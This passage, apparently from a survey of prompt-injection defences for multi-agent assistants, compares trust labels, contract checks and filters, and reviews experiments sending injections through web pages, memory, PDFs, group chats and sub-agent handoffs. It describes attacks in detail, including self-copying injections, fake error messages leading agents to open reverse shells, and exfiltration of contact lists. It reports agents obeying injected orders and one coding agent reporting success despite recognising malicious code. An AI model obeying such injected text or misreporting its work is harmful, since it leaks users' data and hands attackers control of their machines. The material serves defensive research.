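If T means trusted and U means untrusted, then T ⊔ T = T and T ⊔ U = U, so one untrusted input makes the whole output untrusted. A second label can list the people who may read the data. The join of two such labels is the intersection of their lists, because a text based on two documents should go only to people who may read both.

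Costa and colleagues give an email assistant as an example. An agent that has an untrusted email in its context may not take a consequential action, such as sending email to an outside address. Suppose the office assistant has this rule and a second one, that the recipient of an email must be allowed to read everything in the context. The decision at step 5 then goes like this:

| Event | Integrity of the orchestrator's context | Who may read it |
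|---|---|---|
| The user asks for a venue | T | Anyone |
| The sub-agent's summary arrives, labelled U and public | T ⊔ U = U | Anyone |
| The orchestrator loads the contact list, labelled T and staff only | U ⊔ T = U | Staff |
| It proposes to email the venue | The rule requires T: deny | The venue is not staff: deny |

Either rule would have stopped the email without checking the summary's wording, which is the main difference between labels and repeated scanning. A scanner has to judge the text again after the sub-agent rewords it. The harness assigns a label when it fetches the page, based only on where the text came from, and that label still applies to the summary however the sub-agent words it.

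The sub-agent's answer has to take on the labels of everything the sub-agent read, since nobody can reliably tell which page influenced which sentence. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) builds this rule into the programming language developers use to write the agent. A call to a sub-agent returns a labelled result that the privileged model cannot inspect without raising the label of its own context. Unlike Willison's quarantined model, the sub-agent can keep its tools, because the rules restrict how it may use them after it reads untrusted data.

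### CaMeL and FIDES

CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2025, combines labels with two models. Willison welcomed it as a fix for a flaw in his own proposal. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later paper that builds on it, explains how it works:

1. A privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls.
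3. A quarantined model extracts values from untrusted text, and the interpreter stores each value with a record of its sources and permitted readers.
4. Before each tool call, a policy examines the tool, the arguments and their records, and returns "allow" or "deny".

For the venue, the program might fetch the page, extract the price and the address for bookings, and send a short request for a date. Text on the page cannot make the program attach a contact list, because the plan is complete before the quarantined model reads the page. The venue still chooses the address, but the policy can take the address's origin into account. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) contrasts this approach with a sandbox, which restricts what a program may reach. If the sandbox permits outgoing mail, an injected prompt can make the agent send sensitive data in a plausible email. CaMeL can refuse that email because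 of where the data came from.

FIDES, built by Costa and colleagues, keeps the usual agent loop, so its planner can revise its plan as results arrive. It hides a tool result in a variable only when reading it would raise the label of the planner's context. If the planner needs information from hidden text, a quarantined model returns an answer in a fixed format. FIDES adds the format to the label, so a policy can make exceptions for a type of answer, for instance by letting the planner treat a yes or no from a web page as trusted.

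With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo. Without them, FIDES and every other planner in the comparison let attacks through, so the protection comes from the policies rather than from hiding text. With policies enforced, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic planner using GPT-4o, and 16% more using OpenAI's o1 model. With the policies off, its extra machinery reduced completed tasks by 6.3%. Costa and colleagues assume that user messages and tool descriptions are trustworthy, so the guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who publishes a poisoned tool.

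Other researchers have found that CaMeL completes fewer tasks than an undefended agent, though their measurements of the drop differ. *APEX* reports that CaMeL completed 76.3% of AgentDojo's tasks without attacks, against 88.7% for an undefended agent. Zhang and Lu ran it with five other models and measured between 32% and 52%, where undefended agents reached 67% to 90%. One difference between the two sets of tests is the choice of model, and each group was comparing CaMeL with its own defence.

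In Zhang and Lu's tests without attacks, CaMeL completed no AgentDyn tasks with any of the five models. An agent whose plan is written before it reads anything can't easily follow a procedure that it finds on a website halfway through a task. CaMeL's guarantee also seems to have limits in practice, since 13.8% of attacks on ASB-OPI succeeded against it in the *APEX* tests. That benchmark puts the attacker's tools among the agent's own, so the planner may have relied on tool descriptions that the attacker wrote.

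### When everything becomes untrusted

The user asked the office assistant to reserve a date, so it has to write to the venue. But under the table of labels, the orchestrator's context becomes untrusted once it has read the summary, so the rule that stopped the theft also stops an ordinary email asking about 12 June. The join rule never lowers a label, so reading more documents can only make it more restrictive, a problem known as label creep.

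In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated label creep in multi-agent systems, without using language models. Each task was a network of interdependent tool calls, usually 20, divided at random among five agents. Some calls introduced a restrictive label, and any agent that received or passed on labelled material kept the label from then on. The researchers measured the share of tool calls that introduced the label or ran under it, and compared different arrangements of agents with an ideal in which each agent sends results directly to the agents that need them.

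When four of the 20 calls introduced the label, the share was about five percentage points above the ideal in a star, where all messages pass through a central orchestrator. It was four points above in a hierarchy and three in a ring. The office assistant is a star, so its orchestrator collects the labels on material from every channel, including material that it only forwards.

Direct links between agents greatly reduced the loss, with a correlation of −0.96 between link density and loss across the arrangements. But if every agent can talk to every other, 5 agents have 10 links to monitor and 20 agents have 190. Concentrating the sensitive tool calls in a few agents also reduced the spread, though no arrangement, even the ideal one, prevented it. The simulation counts every call under a restrictive label as a loss, while a real policy would block only some of them, so the figures are best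 used to compare designs.

The alternative is to allow exceptions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) names two established kinds. Declassification permits the release of specific secret information. Endorsement lets the system trust specific untrusted data only for a stated purpose, such as using the address on the venue's page for a booking enquiry. A person can make these decisions, but Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users accept 93% of its permission requests and that over time they stop looking closely at what they approve. If a labelling system asked about every email after the agent read its first web page, users would probably get into the habit of approving requests, including one to send out the contact list.

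The same paper discusses softer labels, which would estimate how much each source influenced an output. These might slow the spread, but they would lack the clear yes or no that made labels attractive.

### Checking the action against the request

*APEX* avoids tracking text through the agent altogether. It starts from the observation that an injection does no outside harm until the agent takes an action or releases an answer, and puts its check there. Before the agent reads anything untrusted, a model turns the user's request into a contract. The contract specifies which actions the request authorises and how the agent may arrive at each argument, but leaves the order of work open. For the venue, it might say:

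- obtain details from venue websites;
- choose a venue that is large enough and free in June;
- send that venue a booking request, using the address from its own listing.

When the orchestrator proposes an action, the first check looks for a matching clause and works backwards through it, comparing each argument with records of what the tools returned. A booking request to the listed address passes. An email with the contact list attached fails, whatever text led to it, because no clause authorises the attachment. After a refusal, the system can rebuild the action from the parts that passed or give the remaining work to a new agent whose context does not include the injection.

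This leaves cases where the action is allowed but the attacker has influenced a detail. For these, *APEX* sets traps by replacing a piece of untrusted text, such as an address that the task doesn't need, with a random token that an attacker can't predict. If the token appears as the recipient of an email, the agent must have drawn on text that it had no reason to use under the contract, and the check blocks the email.

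The paper reports tests on six benchmarks covering ordinary tools, skills, and tools that agents reach through MCP, a common protocol for connecting them to outside services. No attacks succeeded on five of the benchmarks, and 0.56% succeeded on the sixth. On AgentDojo without attacks, the agent completed 86.6% of its tasks with the defense, slightly fewer than the 88.7% it completed without it. Removing the check on contracts raised the attack success rate on ASB-OPI from zero to 57.6%. Removing the traps raised the rate to 6.5% on a benchmark of poisoned MCP tools. Even if none of AgentDojo's 629 attacks succeeded, the true success rate for attacks of that kind could be as high as about 0.5%.

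The method's attack success rate also stayed at zero against three attacks that use optimised wording or are disguised as part of the workflow, on the parts of the benchmarks where those attacks apply. CaMeL's rate against one of them rose from 10.8% to 26.3%. These are strong results, but they come from the paper that introduced the method.

The protection is only as good as the contract. An ambiguous request can produce a contract that blocks legitimate work. A request such as "do the tasks in this email" cannot be turned into a contract in advance, because the user has chosen to let the email's content determine the tasks. The method also does not prevent harm that the contract permits. In the paper's example, the user asks the agent to write a reply based on an email thread whose content an attacker controls. Hidden text that merely calls one venue the best in town is probably another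 case, since the user asked for a recommendation based on the websites' content.

### Extending trust piece by piece

Zhang and Lu think that most defences reject too much because they judge outside text only against the user's original request, or one piece at a time. Their system, ATrust, keeps a growing record of what the agent may rely on. The record *E* begins with the user's request *q*. At each step *t*, a small model divides the new tool result into segments and tags each as related or unrelated to the task. The system condenses the related segments into Δ*E*ₜ and adds them to the record:

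*E*₀ = *q*

*E*ₜ = Append(*E*ₜ₋₁, Δ*E*ₜ)

The model judges each new result against everything in the record so far. For example, an email containing a verification code would look irrelevant if the model considered only the request to book a table, but the email is clearly needed once the record shows that the booking site requires a code.

With GPT-4o as the agent's model, ATrust reduced the attack success rate on AgentDyn from 37.8% to 4.4%. When there were no attacks, the agent completed 63.3% of tasks with ATrust and 53.3% without it. ATrust used 9% to 16% more tokens. With GPT-4o-mini, the attack success rate was 3.6% with the growing record, but 14.0% when the system judged every result against the original request alone. Zhang and Lu had trained their small model specifically for this job, and when they replaced it with a much larger general-purpose model, the rate was 35.1%.

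The venue's rule looks like a hard case for ATrust, which tests whether a segment is relevant to the task. A condition for holding a date is highly relevant to reserving one. If the model admits the rule, the rule joins the record that the model judges later text against, and a follow-up email asking where the contact list is would look relevant too. Zhang and Lu's own tests point to this weakness. The injection success rate rose from 3.6% to 12.1% when they put a sentence before each injection claiming that the following sources were all trusted and useful, and to 8.3% when they used an automated search for better wordings. Both rates are far below the undefended agent's 50.2%, but a defence that one added sentence can weaken this much should not be the only check between a web page and an email tool.

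### What developers recommend and deploy

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, recommends a check at every boundary. Its *AGENTSEC08-BP01 Multi-layer input validation and prompt injection defense* tells developers to list every route into an agent's context, including user messages, tool outputs, retrieved content, memory reads and messages between agents, and to put at least one validation control on each. The first mistake it warns against is checking only the user's input, and it says that developers most often miss retrieved content. A companion page, *Design principles*, adds that "The agent itself is not a trust boundary." In the office assistant, this means the research sub-agent's summary needs a check even though the developers built the sub-agent themselves.

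AWS suggests using its own commercial scanner, Bedrock Guardrails, which developers configure once and call at each boundary. This is consistent and easy to maintain, but a single detector has the same blind spots at every boundary. AWS recommends blocking text even on a low-confidence match for a prompt attack, which is risky because fewer tasks were completed when Zhang and Lu tested filters that discard text. Elsewhere, AWS does warn about false alarms, saying that vague definitions of forbidden topics flag legitimate content and lead teams to weaken or disable the guardrails. It also suggests limiting agents to approved websites where feasible, which would rule out a search for venues nobody has used before.

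According to Anthropic, Claude Code uses different checks at different boundaries. The probe scans what the agent reads. A separate classifier, itself a language model, examines the riskier actions before they run. Anthropic removes tool results and the agent's own explanations from the classifier's input, leaving only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. This prevents arguments from a web page or a hijacked agent from reaching the classifier. But the classifier sometimes can't determine where the agent got a detail, such as the number of a job it wants to cancel.

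The same classifier runs at both ends of a handoff to a sub-agent. When the orchestrator delegates a task, the classifier can refuse the delegation. This matters because the sub-agent receives the orchestrator's instruction as if it were a user's message, so everything in it would look authorised from then on. When the sub-agent returns its results, the classifier reviews its full history of actions, in case something the sub-agent read hijacked it. If the history looks suspicious, the system puts a warning in front of the results but still passes them on.

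The return check would probably miss the venue attack. The research sub-agent opened some web pages and wrote a summary, so nothing in its history looks suspicious. The check on actions is more likely to catch the attack, because its input would include a request to find a venue, then an email sending the staff contact list to an outside address, and nothing from the user that authorises the email. Anthropic gives a similar example, in which a file contains instructions for the agent to post its secret settings to a web address. The classifier is not shown the file, but the posting still goes against what the user asked for.

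In Anthropic's tests, this classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by the company's employees. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out, and 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few real cases, the true miss rate for them could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. These tests don't measure how often the probe catches an injection, or how often the warning on a sub-agent's results changes what the orchestrator does.

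## Experiments that send the same attack through different channels

A developer who tests an agent only with poisoned web pages learns little about how it handles poisoned email or a poisoned memory store. Testing one channel would be enough if agents resisted an attack equally well on every channel. Several research groups have checked whether they do by planting the same attack, or nearly the same one, in different places. In *Kill-Chain Canaries*, Wang and Zhang (2026) also recorded how far the attack got inside the agent each time.

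### Following a token through the agent

Most tests record only whether the agent ended up doing what the attacker wanted. When it didn't, a sub-agent may have left the injection out of its summary, or the orchestrator may have read it and ignored it. To tell these cases apart, Wang and Zhang put a random token in every injection, "SECRET-" followed by eight characters, and logged each tool result and tool call that contained it. They distinguish four stages:

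1. **Exposed:** the token appears in something a tool returns to the agent.
2. **Persisted:** the agent writes the token to memory.
3. **Relayed:** a second agent reads the token from memory.
4. **Executed:** the token appears in an outgoing call, such as an email.

Wang and Zhang ran 950 trials in March and April 2026, some of them without an attack, using GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek Chat v3, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The user's task is always to summarise a document and email the summary to a supervisor. The injection tells the agent to send a report to the attacker's address as well. The six channels they count are web text, stored memory, tool results, PDFs with visible injections, PDFs with invisible ones, and audio. The five defence conditions were no defence, each of three defences alone, and all three together.

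The text experiments used four set-ups. In the first, the researchers placed the injection in the agent's memory before the session began. In the second, it arrived in a web page or database record that the agent fetched. The third was a relay, in which agent A read a poisoned web page and wrote a summary to shared memory, and agent B read the summary and could send email. In the fourth, the injection told the agent to raise its own permissions before doing anything else. Wang (2026), in an earlier version of *Kill-Chain Canaries*, lists how many attacks succeeded when there was no defence:

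| Set-up | GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek | GPT-5-mini | Claude Haiku | Claude Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored memory | 12 of 12 | 0 of 24 | 0 of 36 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Tool result | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 36 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Two-agent relay | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 3 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Permissions first | 0 of 28 | 1 of 28 | 1 of 36 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

DeepSeek's overall rate of 25% does not describe how it handled attacks through either stored memory or tool results. A developer who tested only one of these channels would conclude either that it was safe (stored memory) or that it had no resistance at all (tool results).

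GPT-4o-mini's overall rate, which Wang and Zhang give as 53%, is just as uninformative. The model obeyed every injection in three set-ups and none in the fourth, so the average mostly depends on how many runs of the fourth the researchers included. They attribute the failures in the fourth to a blatant two-step payload and don't claim that the models resist this kind of attack. The 53% also differs slightly from the table, which gives 28 successes in 56 runs, or 50%. The overall total includes four pilot runs as well, but they report elsewhere that every pilot attack failed, which would lower the rate to 47%.

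Wang and Zhang suggest that DeepSeek trusts stored memory less than live tool results, though they say they can't verify this from outside the model. Their own relay results count against this explanation, because Agent B also reads the injection from memory with the same tool, and DeepSeek obeyed it in all eight runs. The cause may instead be the wording of the stored record or the task around it.

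The difference between 0 of 24 and 8 of 8 is too large to be luck, and the zero recurred in three batches of runs over 17 days. But the runs contain less information than their number suggests. The researchers set the models' temperature to zero, which makes a model pick the most likely token at each step, so repeats of the same task tend to come out nearly the same. The reported confidence intervals nevertheless treat the runs as independent. All the runs also use one kind of task and undisguised orders, so the results may not apply to other requests or subtler attacks.

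### Where the Claude models dropped the token

No attack succeeded in the 164 undefended text and pilot runs with the two Claude models. In the 40 relay runs among them, agent A read the poisoned page and wrote a summary without the token, so the token never reached shared memory. GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek copied the token into memory every time. GPT-5-mini copied it in 3 of 20 runs, and the attack succeeded in all three.

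Wang and Zhang conclude that the Claude models' defence acts when they write to memory. They recommend sending every write to shared memory through a model that has passed this kind of test, whatever models the other agents use. In the office assistant, that would make the research sub-agent's model a choke point for web content without requiring extra software.

The evidence for this is weaker than "0 of 164" makes it look, because only one of the four text set-ups, the relay, is built around a memory write. In the stored-memory set-up, Claude Haiku and Claude Sonnet read a record that was already poisoned and still didn't obey it, so filtering on the way into memory wasn't what protected them.

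The token is also only a stand-in for the attacker's instruction, and a summary can drop the token but keep the instruction. If the venue's hidden text had contained a random token, the research sub-agent would probably have left it out while reporting the false rule about the contact list, and the log would have recorded a blocked attack. A competent summariser has a good reason to omit an order to email a stranger, which doesn't belong in a summary of research notes, but it has no such reason to omit the venue's rule.

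### Mixed pairs of agents

Wang and Zhang repeated the relay with PDFs. Here agent A extracted the text of a poisoned document and wrote a summary to memory, and agent B read it and sent a report. Wang gives the results for four pairs of different models, with three attacked runs each:

| Agent A (writes) | Agent B (reads) | Token in memory | Token in B's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | GPT-4o-mini | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
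| GPT-4o-mini | Claude Haiku | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| DeepSeek | GPT-4o-mini | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Claude Haiku did not pass the attack on when it wrote notes, but when it read GPT-4o-mini's poisoned notes, it executed the attack in 67% of runs by the paper's measure. Wang and Zhang suggest that the model's defence works when it writes but not when it reads. They call this a hypothesis because, with three runs, the true rate could be anywhere from 21% to 94%.

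This reading fits poorly with the 20 runs in which Claude Haiku read a poisoned memory record and never followed its instruction. The attack succeeded in two of the three relay runs, and although that sample is small, chance alone probably doesn't explain the difference. If the runs were independent and the two situations equally risky, both successes would fall among the relay runs about once in 84 times. GPT-4o-mini may have reworded the instruction so that it looked like part of the document.

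It is also possible that Claude Haiku didn't follow the injected instructions. In the log, an attack counts as executed when the token appears in agent B's report, so a report that only quoted the poisoned notes would count too. Wang and Zhang acknowledge a version of this problem, in which a model quotes the token while refusing. They inspected 22 compromised runs by hand and found no such case, but all 22 were text runs, and the 67% comes from PDFs.

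GPT-4o-mini's results are also puzzling. When it played both roles with a visible injection, it wrote the token to memory in all three runs and then ignored it, yet it acted on DeepSeek's notes every time. Wang and Zhang suggest that DeepSeek copies the instruction word for word, while GPT-4o-mini paraphrases it until it is too vague to follow. But DeepSeek, and apparently Claude Haiku, did follow GPT-4o-mini's notes.

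In the other PDF runs, each model worked with a copy of itself. DeepSeek executed all six attacks, and neither Claude model wrote the token to memory. GPT-5-mini never opened the PDFs, so its results don't measure its resistance. For half the attacks, the researchers hid the injection in one-point white text, which readers can't see but text-extraction software returns before the visible abstract. GPT-4o-mini obeyed one of three hidden injections and none of three visible ones, but six runs are too few to show that hiding the text helps. Small pilots with audio recordings and PDF metadata produced no successful attacks, but with only four runs per model, the true success rate for any one model could still be almost 50%.

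### Channel mismatch

Wang and Zhang use the term channel mismatch for a defence that works as designed but covers a channel the attack doesn't use. They tried three defences and the combination of all three on GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek, in the tool-result and relay set-ups. They report that every attack succeeded under every defence, although nobody had adapted the attacks to the defences. Their explanations are:

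- Spotlighting marks the content of documents, but the injection arrived in a tool result.
- The detector is a second language model that reads the agent's outgoing queries, while the injection was in the incoming text.
- The write filter scans for keywords when the agent writes to memory. The researchers had seeded the poisoned record before the session started, so it never passed through the filter.

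The general idea is sound, and the office assistant's filter on user messages is an example. But the explanations fit some experiments better than others.

The detector is the best fit. It also failed on PDFs, where DeepSeek executed every visible injection with or without it. It checked for signs of injection in queries that need not contain any. The theft itself is an outgoing call, though, so a check at the same boundary that compared the call with the user's request, as *APEX* and Claude Code's classifier do, might have flagged an email to an unknown address.

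The explanation contradicts the paper's own description of spotlighting. Wang and Zhang define this defence as wrapping tool results in document tags, so an injection that came in a tool result should have been inside the tags. If so, the marking was in the right place and the models ignored it. That would not be surprising, because Hines and colleagues had advised against plain delimiters, and it would not be evidence about their stronger methods. Wang and Zhang also report that spotlighting reduced GPT-4o-mini's task success from 63% to 50%, but the cell had eight runs, so this is a difference of one run.

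*WebMCP-Phalanx* (2026) shows a clearer mismatch in agents that work inside a web browser. An attacker can put the injection in a tool's description, which the agent sees when the tool registers, or in the content the tool returns later. Trust labels assigned at registration gave almost no protection against either attack. The returned content didn't exist yet when the system assigned the labels, and labeling a malicious tool "trusted" slightly increased the success of attacks through its description. Replacing returned content with placeholders stopped nearly all attacks through that content, but attacks through the description could still succeed because the agent saw the tool's name and would call the tool if the name suited the task.

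Monitoring software can have the same blind spot. Wang and Zhang trained a classifier to recognise compromised runs from the agent's behaviour, but it did no better than guessing on a set-up missing from its training data. The harm is also easy to overlook in the final result, because a compromised agent often sends the supervisor the correct summary before or after it emails the attacker. DeepSeek sometimes finished the user's whole task before carrying out the injected instruction, up to 12 steps after reading it.

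### Two results for the write filter

The write filter's results are the hardest to reconcile. Seeding explains why the filter would miss an attack in the stored-memory set-up, but Wang and Zhang report failures in the other two. In the tool-result set-up, the injection can go straight from a web page to an email without being written to memory, so the filter may never scan it. In the relay set-up, however, agent A writes the poisoned summary to memory through the call that the filter scans, yet the paper reports 100% attack success with the filter on.

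On PDFs, the filter appears to work perfectly. The agents again communicate only through memory, and the filter reduced DeepSeek's successful attacks from six of six to none of six. GPT-4o-mini went from one of three to none of six with the hidden injections, which shows little. Wang and Zhang then call the filter the only defence that blocks at the correct stage and say it does so on every surface they evaluated. This can't be true if the relay result is right.

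Luck can't account for a gap between every run and none, but there are several other possible explanations:

- The keyword list may match the wording of the PDF injections and miss the wording of the web injections, or the way agent A rewrote them.
- Agent A may have carried out the attack itself. In the text experiments, a token in any outgoing call counts as execution, whereas in the PDF experiments only agent B's report counts. A filter on memory can't stop agent A from sending an email.
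- The software may have changed. The researchers ran the PDF experiments on 1 April, five days after the last text runs.
- The text result may be misreported. Four defence conditions, two models and two set-ups make 16 combinations, and eight runs of each would be 128 runs. The paper counts only 80 attacked text runs with a defence, so some cells must be smaller than it says or combine several conditions.

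Counting the stages the token reached in the defended relay runs would settle much of this. If the token reached memory with the filter on, the filter let it through, and if it was executed without reaching memory, agent A acted alone. Wang and Zhang have released their code and logs, so others can check. Until someone does, neither 100% nor 0% is a reliable estimate of what a filter on memory writes can do. Wang and Zhang also describe all their defences as lightweight approximations.

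### The same instruction in 36 places

The five models in these experiments were mostly small or old even in March 2026, and the GPT-4o-mini version dates from July 2024. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where You Inject Matters*, tested eight newer and older models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, and controlled the comparison more tightly. They built 30 long tasks in coding, office work and general tool use, with 36 places to hide an injection. For each of 24 attack goals, they kept the wording identical and changed only its location. Scripts checked whether the attack had worked. The main rates count only runs in which the agent read the injection, so runs in which it never opened the file don't lower them.

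GPT-5.4 followed an injection in a project's README or TODO file 2.6 times as often, on average, as the same injection in a code or data file. One attack involving SQL injection succeeded 79% of the time in the README, 59% in the TODO file, 28% in a data file and 11% in a code file. People write READMEs to tell readers how to work with a project, which may be why the model is more likely to follow instructions there. The ranking did not hold for every goal. An attack labelled "bias" worked in 10% of cases from a code file and never from the README.

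The most vulnerable channels also differed between models. GPT-4o was most vulnerable to web pages, reviews and local files, and Gemini 3.1 Pro to calendar entries and documents in cloud storage. This agrees with Wang and Zhang's main result, although the contrasts are usually smaller than DeepSeek's jump from 0% to 100%. A developer who filters the weakest channel first may therefore have to measure again after switching models.

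An injection's position within a single document matters too. GPT-4o followed 51.2% of injections at the end of a text and 39.5% of those at the beginning, but position made almost no difference with GPT-5.4 as the coding agent.

Guo and colleagues also looked at why attacks failed after the agent had read them. GPT-4o explicitly refused in only 0.7% of these cases and carried on without reacting in 81.3%. GPT-5.4 refused in 33.2% and ignored the rest. When the agent ignores an injection, the user gets no warning of the attack, and the agent may not ignore the next version. Guo and colleagues then trained an attacking model against GPT-4o, and its injections succeeded in 33.3% of tests against GPT-5.4. Three standard attack templates placed in the same locations never succeeded against GPT-5.4. The failure of one attack wording on a channel is therefore weak evidence that the channel is safe.

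### A live assistant with one mislabelled channel

Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026), in *LivePI*, tested OpenClaw on a real server, with working test accounts for email and chat and a small cryptocurrency wallet. They sent the same ten styles of attack, each with the same five goals, through email, a local document and a tutorial on GitHub Gist, a site for sharing text and code. The goals included forwarding a summary of the user's inbox and disabling the firewall. They also tried the five goals in each of three group chats, for 15 attacks in all. The attack success rates were:

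| Channel | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.3-Codex | GLM-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local document | 0% | 12% | 34% | 50% | 30% |
| Email | 2% | 6% | 20% | 6% | 12% |
| Gist tutorial | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Group chat | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In the first three rows, as in the other studies, the channel matters and its effect depends on the model. GLM-5 carried out half of the attacks from a document and none from a tutorial. But the user's request changed along with the channel. In the document tests, the user asked the agent to complete the items on a to-do list in order, so the user partly wanted it to treat the text as instructions. In the email tests, the user only asked it to check five recent messages and reply. Zhao and colleagues report no repeated runs, so small differences between cells mean little.

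The group-chat attacks used different wording, since the attacker addressed the agent by name and told it what to do. Their success is still informative because Zhao and colleagues found in OpenClaw's code that the harness gave group messages the role "user", the same role as the owner's messages, while it gave everything from tools the role "toolResult". OpenClaw's default settings let any group member address the agent, and the attack worked even from an account that had never paired with it. All five models received a stranger's order labelled as coming from the user and followed it. Claude Opus 4.6, which resisted almost all the attacks sent by email, did no better than the others.

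Zhao and colleagues then added a filter on incoming text and a second check that could allow a tool call, block it or send it to a person for review. With GPT-5.3-Codex, this stopped every attack in the benchmark, including those from group chats. On ordinary tasks, it interrupted 9 of 899 tool calls. They had written seven of the rules for the resources that their own attacks targeted, so the perfect score doesn't carry over to other attacks. But a rule about access to the wallet, like other checks on actions, also covers channels added later.

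### Why the rankings disagree

Studies disagree about whether the user's own channel is the most dangerous. In *ASPI* (2026), attacks through tool results almost never worked on frontier models during ordinary tasks, while attacks in the user's messages succeeded more than 60% to 80% of the time on the same models. In *An Empirical Study on the Security Vulnerabilities of GPTs* (2025), which tested customised versions of ChatGPT, indirect injection succeeded in 92.2% of attempts and poisoned knowledge files in 95.4%, both higher than any method of direct injection.

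The second study did not use the same attack in every channel. Its direct attacks used various tricks, one of which, role play, succeeded only 30.8% of the time, so its ranking reflects both the channel and the quality of the attack. *ClawSafety* (2026) has the same limitation by design, because it refined each attack to suit a skill file, an email or a web page. This is closer to what a real attacker would do, but it can't show how much the channel alone matters.

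*ASPI* also reports that attacks succeeded much more often when they came in the user's answer to an agent's question than when they came in ordinary tool results, even though both arrived as structured tool output. The risk therefore depends on more than the channel, apparently because an agent that has just asked for instructions is more likely to follow the ones it gets. If the office assistant's orchestrator asked the research sub-agent how to reserve the date, the venue's false rule would come back as the answer.

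## Experiments on messages passed between agents

The office assistant's orchestrator reads the research sub-agent's message, not the venue's page, and its developers built it to request and use that message. If models follow another agent's words more readily than the same words on a web page, this handoff helps the attacker. Several groups have tested attacks that travel from agent to agent, mostly on models from 2024 and 2025, but fewer have tested a defence at the handoff.

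### A prompt that copies itself

In a chain of agents, often only the first one reads outside content. An injection that takes over this agent may go no further, because nothing makes the agent repeat it. Lee and Tiwari (2024), in *Prompt Infection*, added an order to do so. Their injection tells an agent to drop its task, gives each type of agent a job, leaves a space for collected data, and tells the agent to copy the whole text into its output. A data theft goes like this:

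1. A document reader opens a poisoned file and repeats the injection in its output.
2. An agent with database access reads that output, adds customer records to the space for data, and repeats the injection.
3. A coding agent writes a program that sends the records to the attacker.

Lee and Tiwari ran the self-copying attack on GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, using 120 user instructions that involved email, PDFs and web pages. They compared it with a simpler injection that made the first agent pass on a single instruction. When all the agents shared the full message history, copying raised the success of scams, malware links and manipulated content by about 14% with GPT-4o and 209% with GPT-3.5 Turbo. In data thefts involving more than three agents, the simpler injection did about 8% better, probably because copying gave each agent one more thing to get wrong.

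When each agent saw only part of the history, the copying injection succeeded about 20% less often, and the simpler one often failed to get past the second agent. A shared history can carry the injection to the last agent even if the agents in between ignore it. Without a shared history, the attack ends if a single agent drops the text, so one working check anywhere along the chain would be enough to stop it.

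The attack succeeded more often against GPT-4o than against GPT-3.5 Turbo. When an attack on GPT-4o failed, the model had usually ignored it (66% of failures with the copying injection, against 9% for GPT-3.5 Turbo). GPT-3.5 Turbo more often garbled the injection or did nothing useful. A breakdown of the failures can't show that GPT-4o is better at resisting injections, though Lee and Tiwari take it as a sign of that.

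In a simulated town, up to 50 agents talked in random pairs and kept memories, and a model scored each memory's importance from 1 to 10. The injection included a line telling this model to answer 10, which raised the injection's average score from 1.94 to 10 when GPT-4o was the scorer. With that line, the injection spread to all 50 agents after about 11 turns. Without it, other memories displaced the injection, which died out after three turns. A model that checks messages passed between agents has the same weakness, since it has to read the text it is judging.

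### A false error message

These experiments don't show whether agents trust each other more than outside text, because nobody gave an agent the same text from both sources. Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, came closer. Their attack looks like a routine technical problem:

1. The user asks the system to show the contents of a file.
2. A file-reading agent opens it. The file begins with a false error message, which claims that the file can only be viewed by running it as a program.
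3. The agent reports the error to the orchestrator.
4. The orchestrator tells a code-running agent to run the file. This opens a reverse shell, a connection that lets the attacker control the computer remotely.

Triedman and colleagues tested three open-source frameworks for building multi-agent systems: AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT. They tested AutoGen with three ways of coordinating its agents. In the main version of the attack, a web page led the system to download a malicious file. They ran each combination of model and coordination method 60 times, with two wordings of the user's request and three styles of error message. As a baseline, the user asked for the malicious action directly.

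| Model | Ran malicious code when the user asked for it | Ran it after visiting the web page |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 70% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6% | 83% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 37% | 63% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 41% | 33% |

The last column is a simple average of the paper's results for each coordination method. The paper's summary gives 45% to 64%, averaged over models, but it seems to swap the AutoGen averages for web pages and local files, since each matches the individual results for the other. The individual web results average between 49% and 77%, depending on the coordination method, so the attack worked somewhat better than the summary indicates.

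Triedman and colleagues describe the sub-agents as confused deputies that turn an attacker's request into a trusted report from a trusted agent. The two columns for GPT-4o differ sharply, but the sender is not the only thing that changes between them. A user's request for a reverse shell is plainly harmful, while the error message contains only an instruction to run a file in order to read it. Three older injection templates, which use more obvious orders, worked at most 1% of the time on the same systems. Disguising the harmful request may therefore explain much of the result.

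In the logs, warnings also got lost between agents. In several Crew AI runs, the coding agent recognised the code as malicious and wrote warnings into it, but reported success to the orchestrator, which then told the agent to run the code. In an AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write the malicious program. The file-reading agent then wrote one, with a comment that nobody should execute it, and the code-running agent executed it. One sub-agent's refusal did not protect the system, because the other agents kept trying to finish the task. Triedman and colleagues tested no defences.

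### One command from three senders

Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, compared senders more directly. They tried to get agents to install malware through a terminal, the text interface for giving a computer commands. The command reached the agent in three ways:

- The user typed it.
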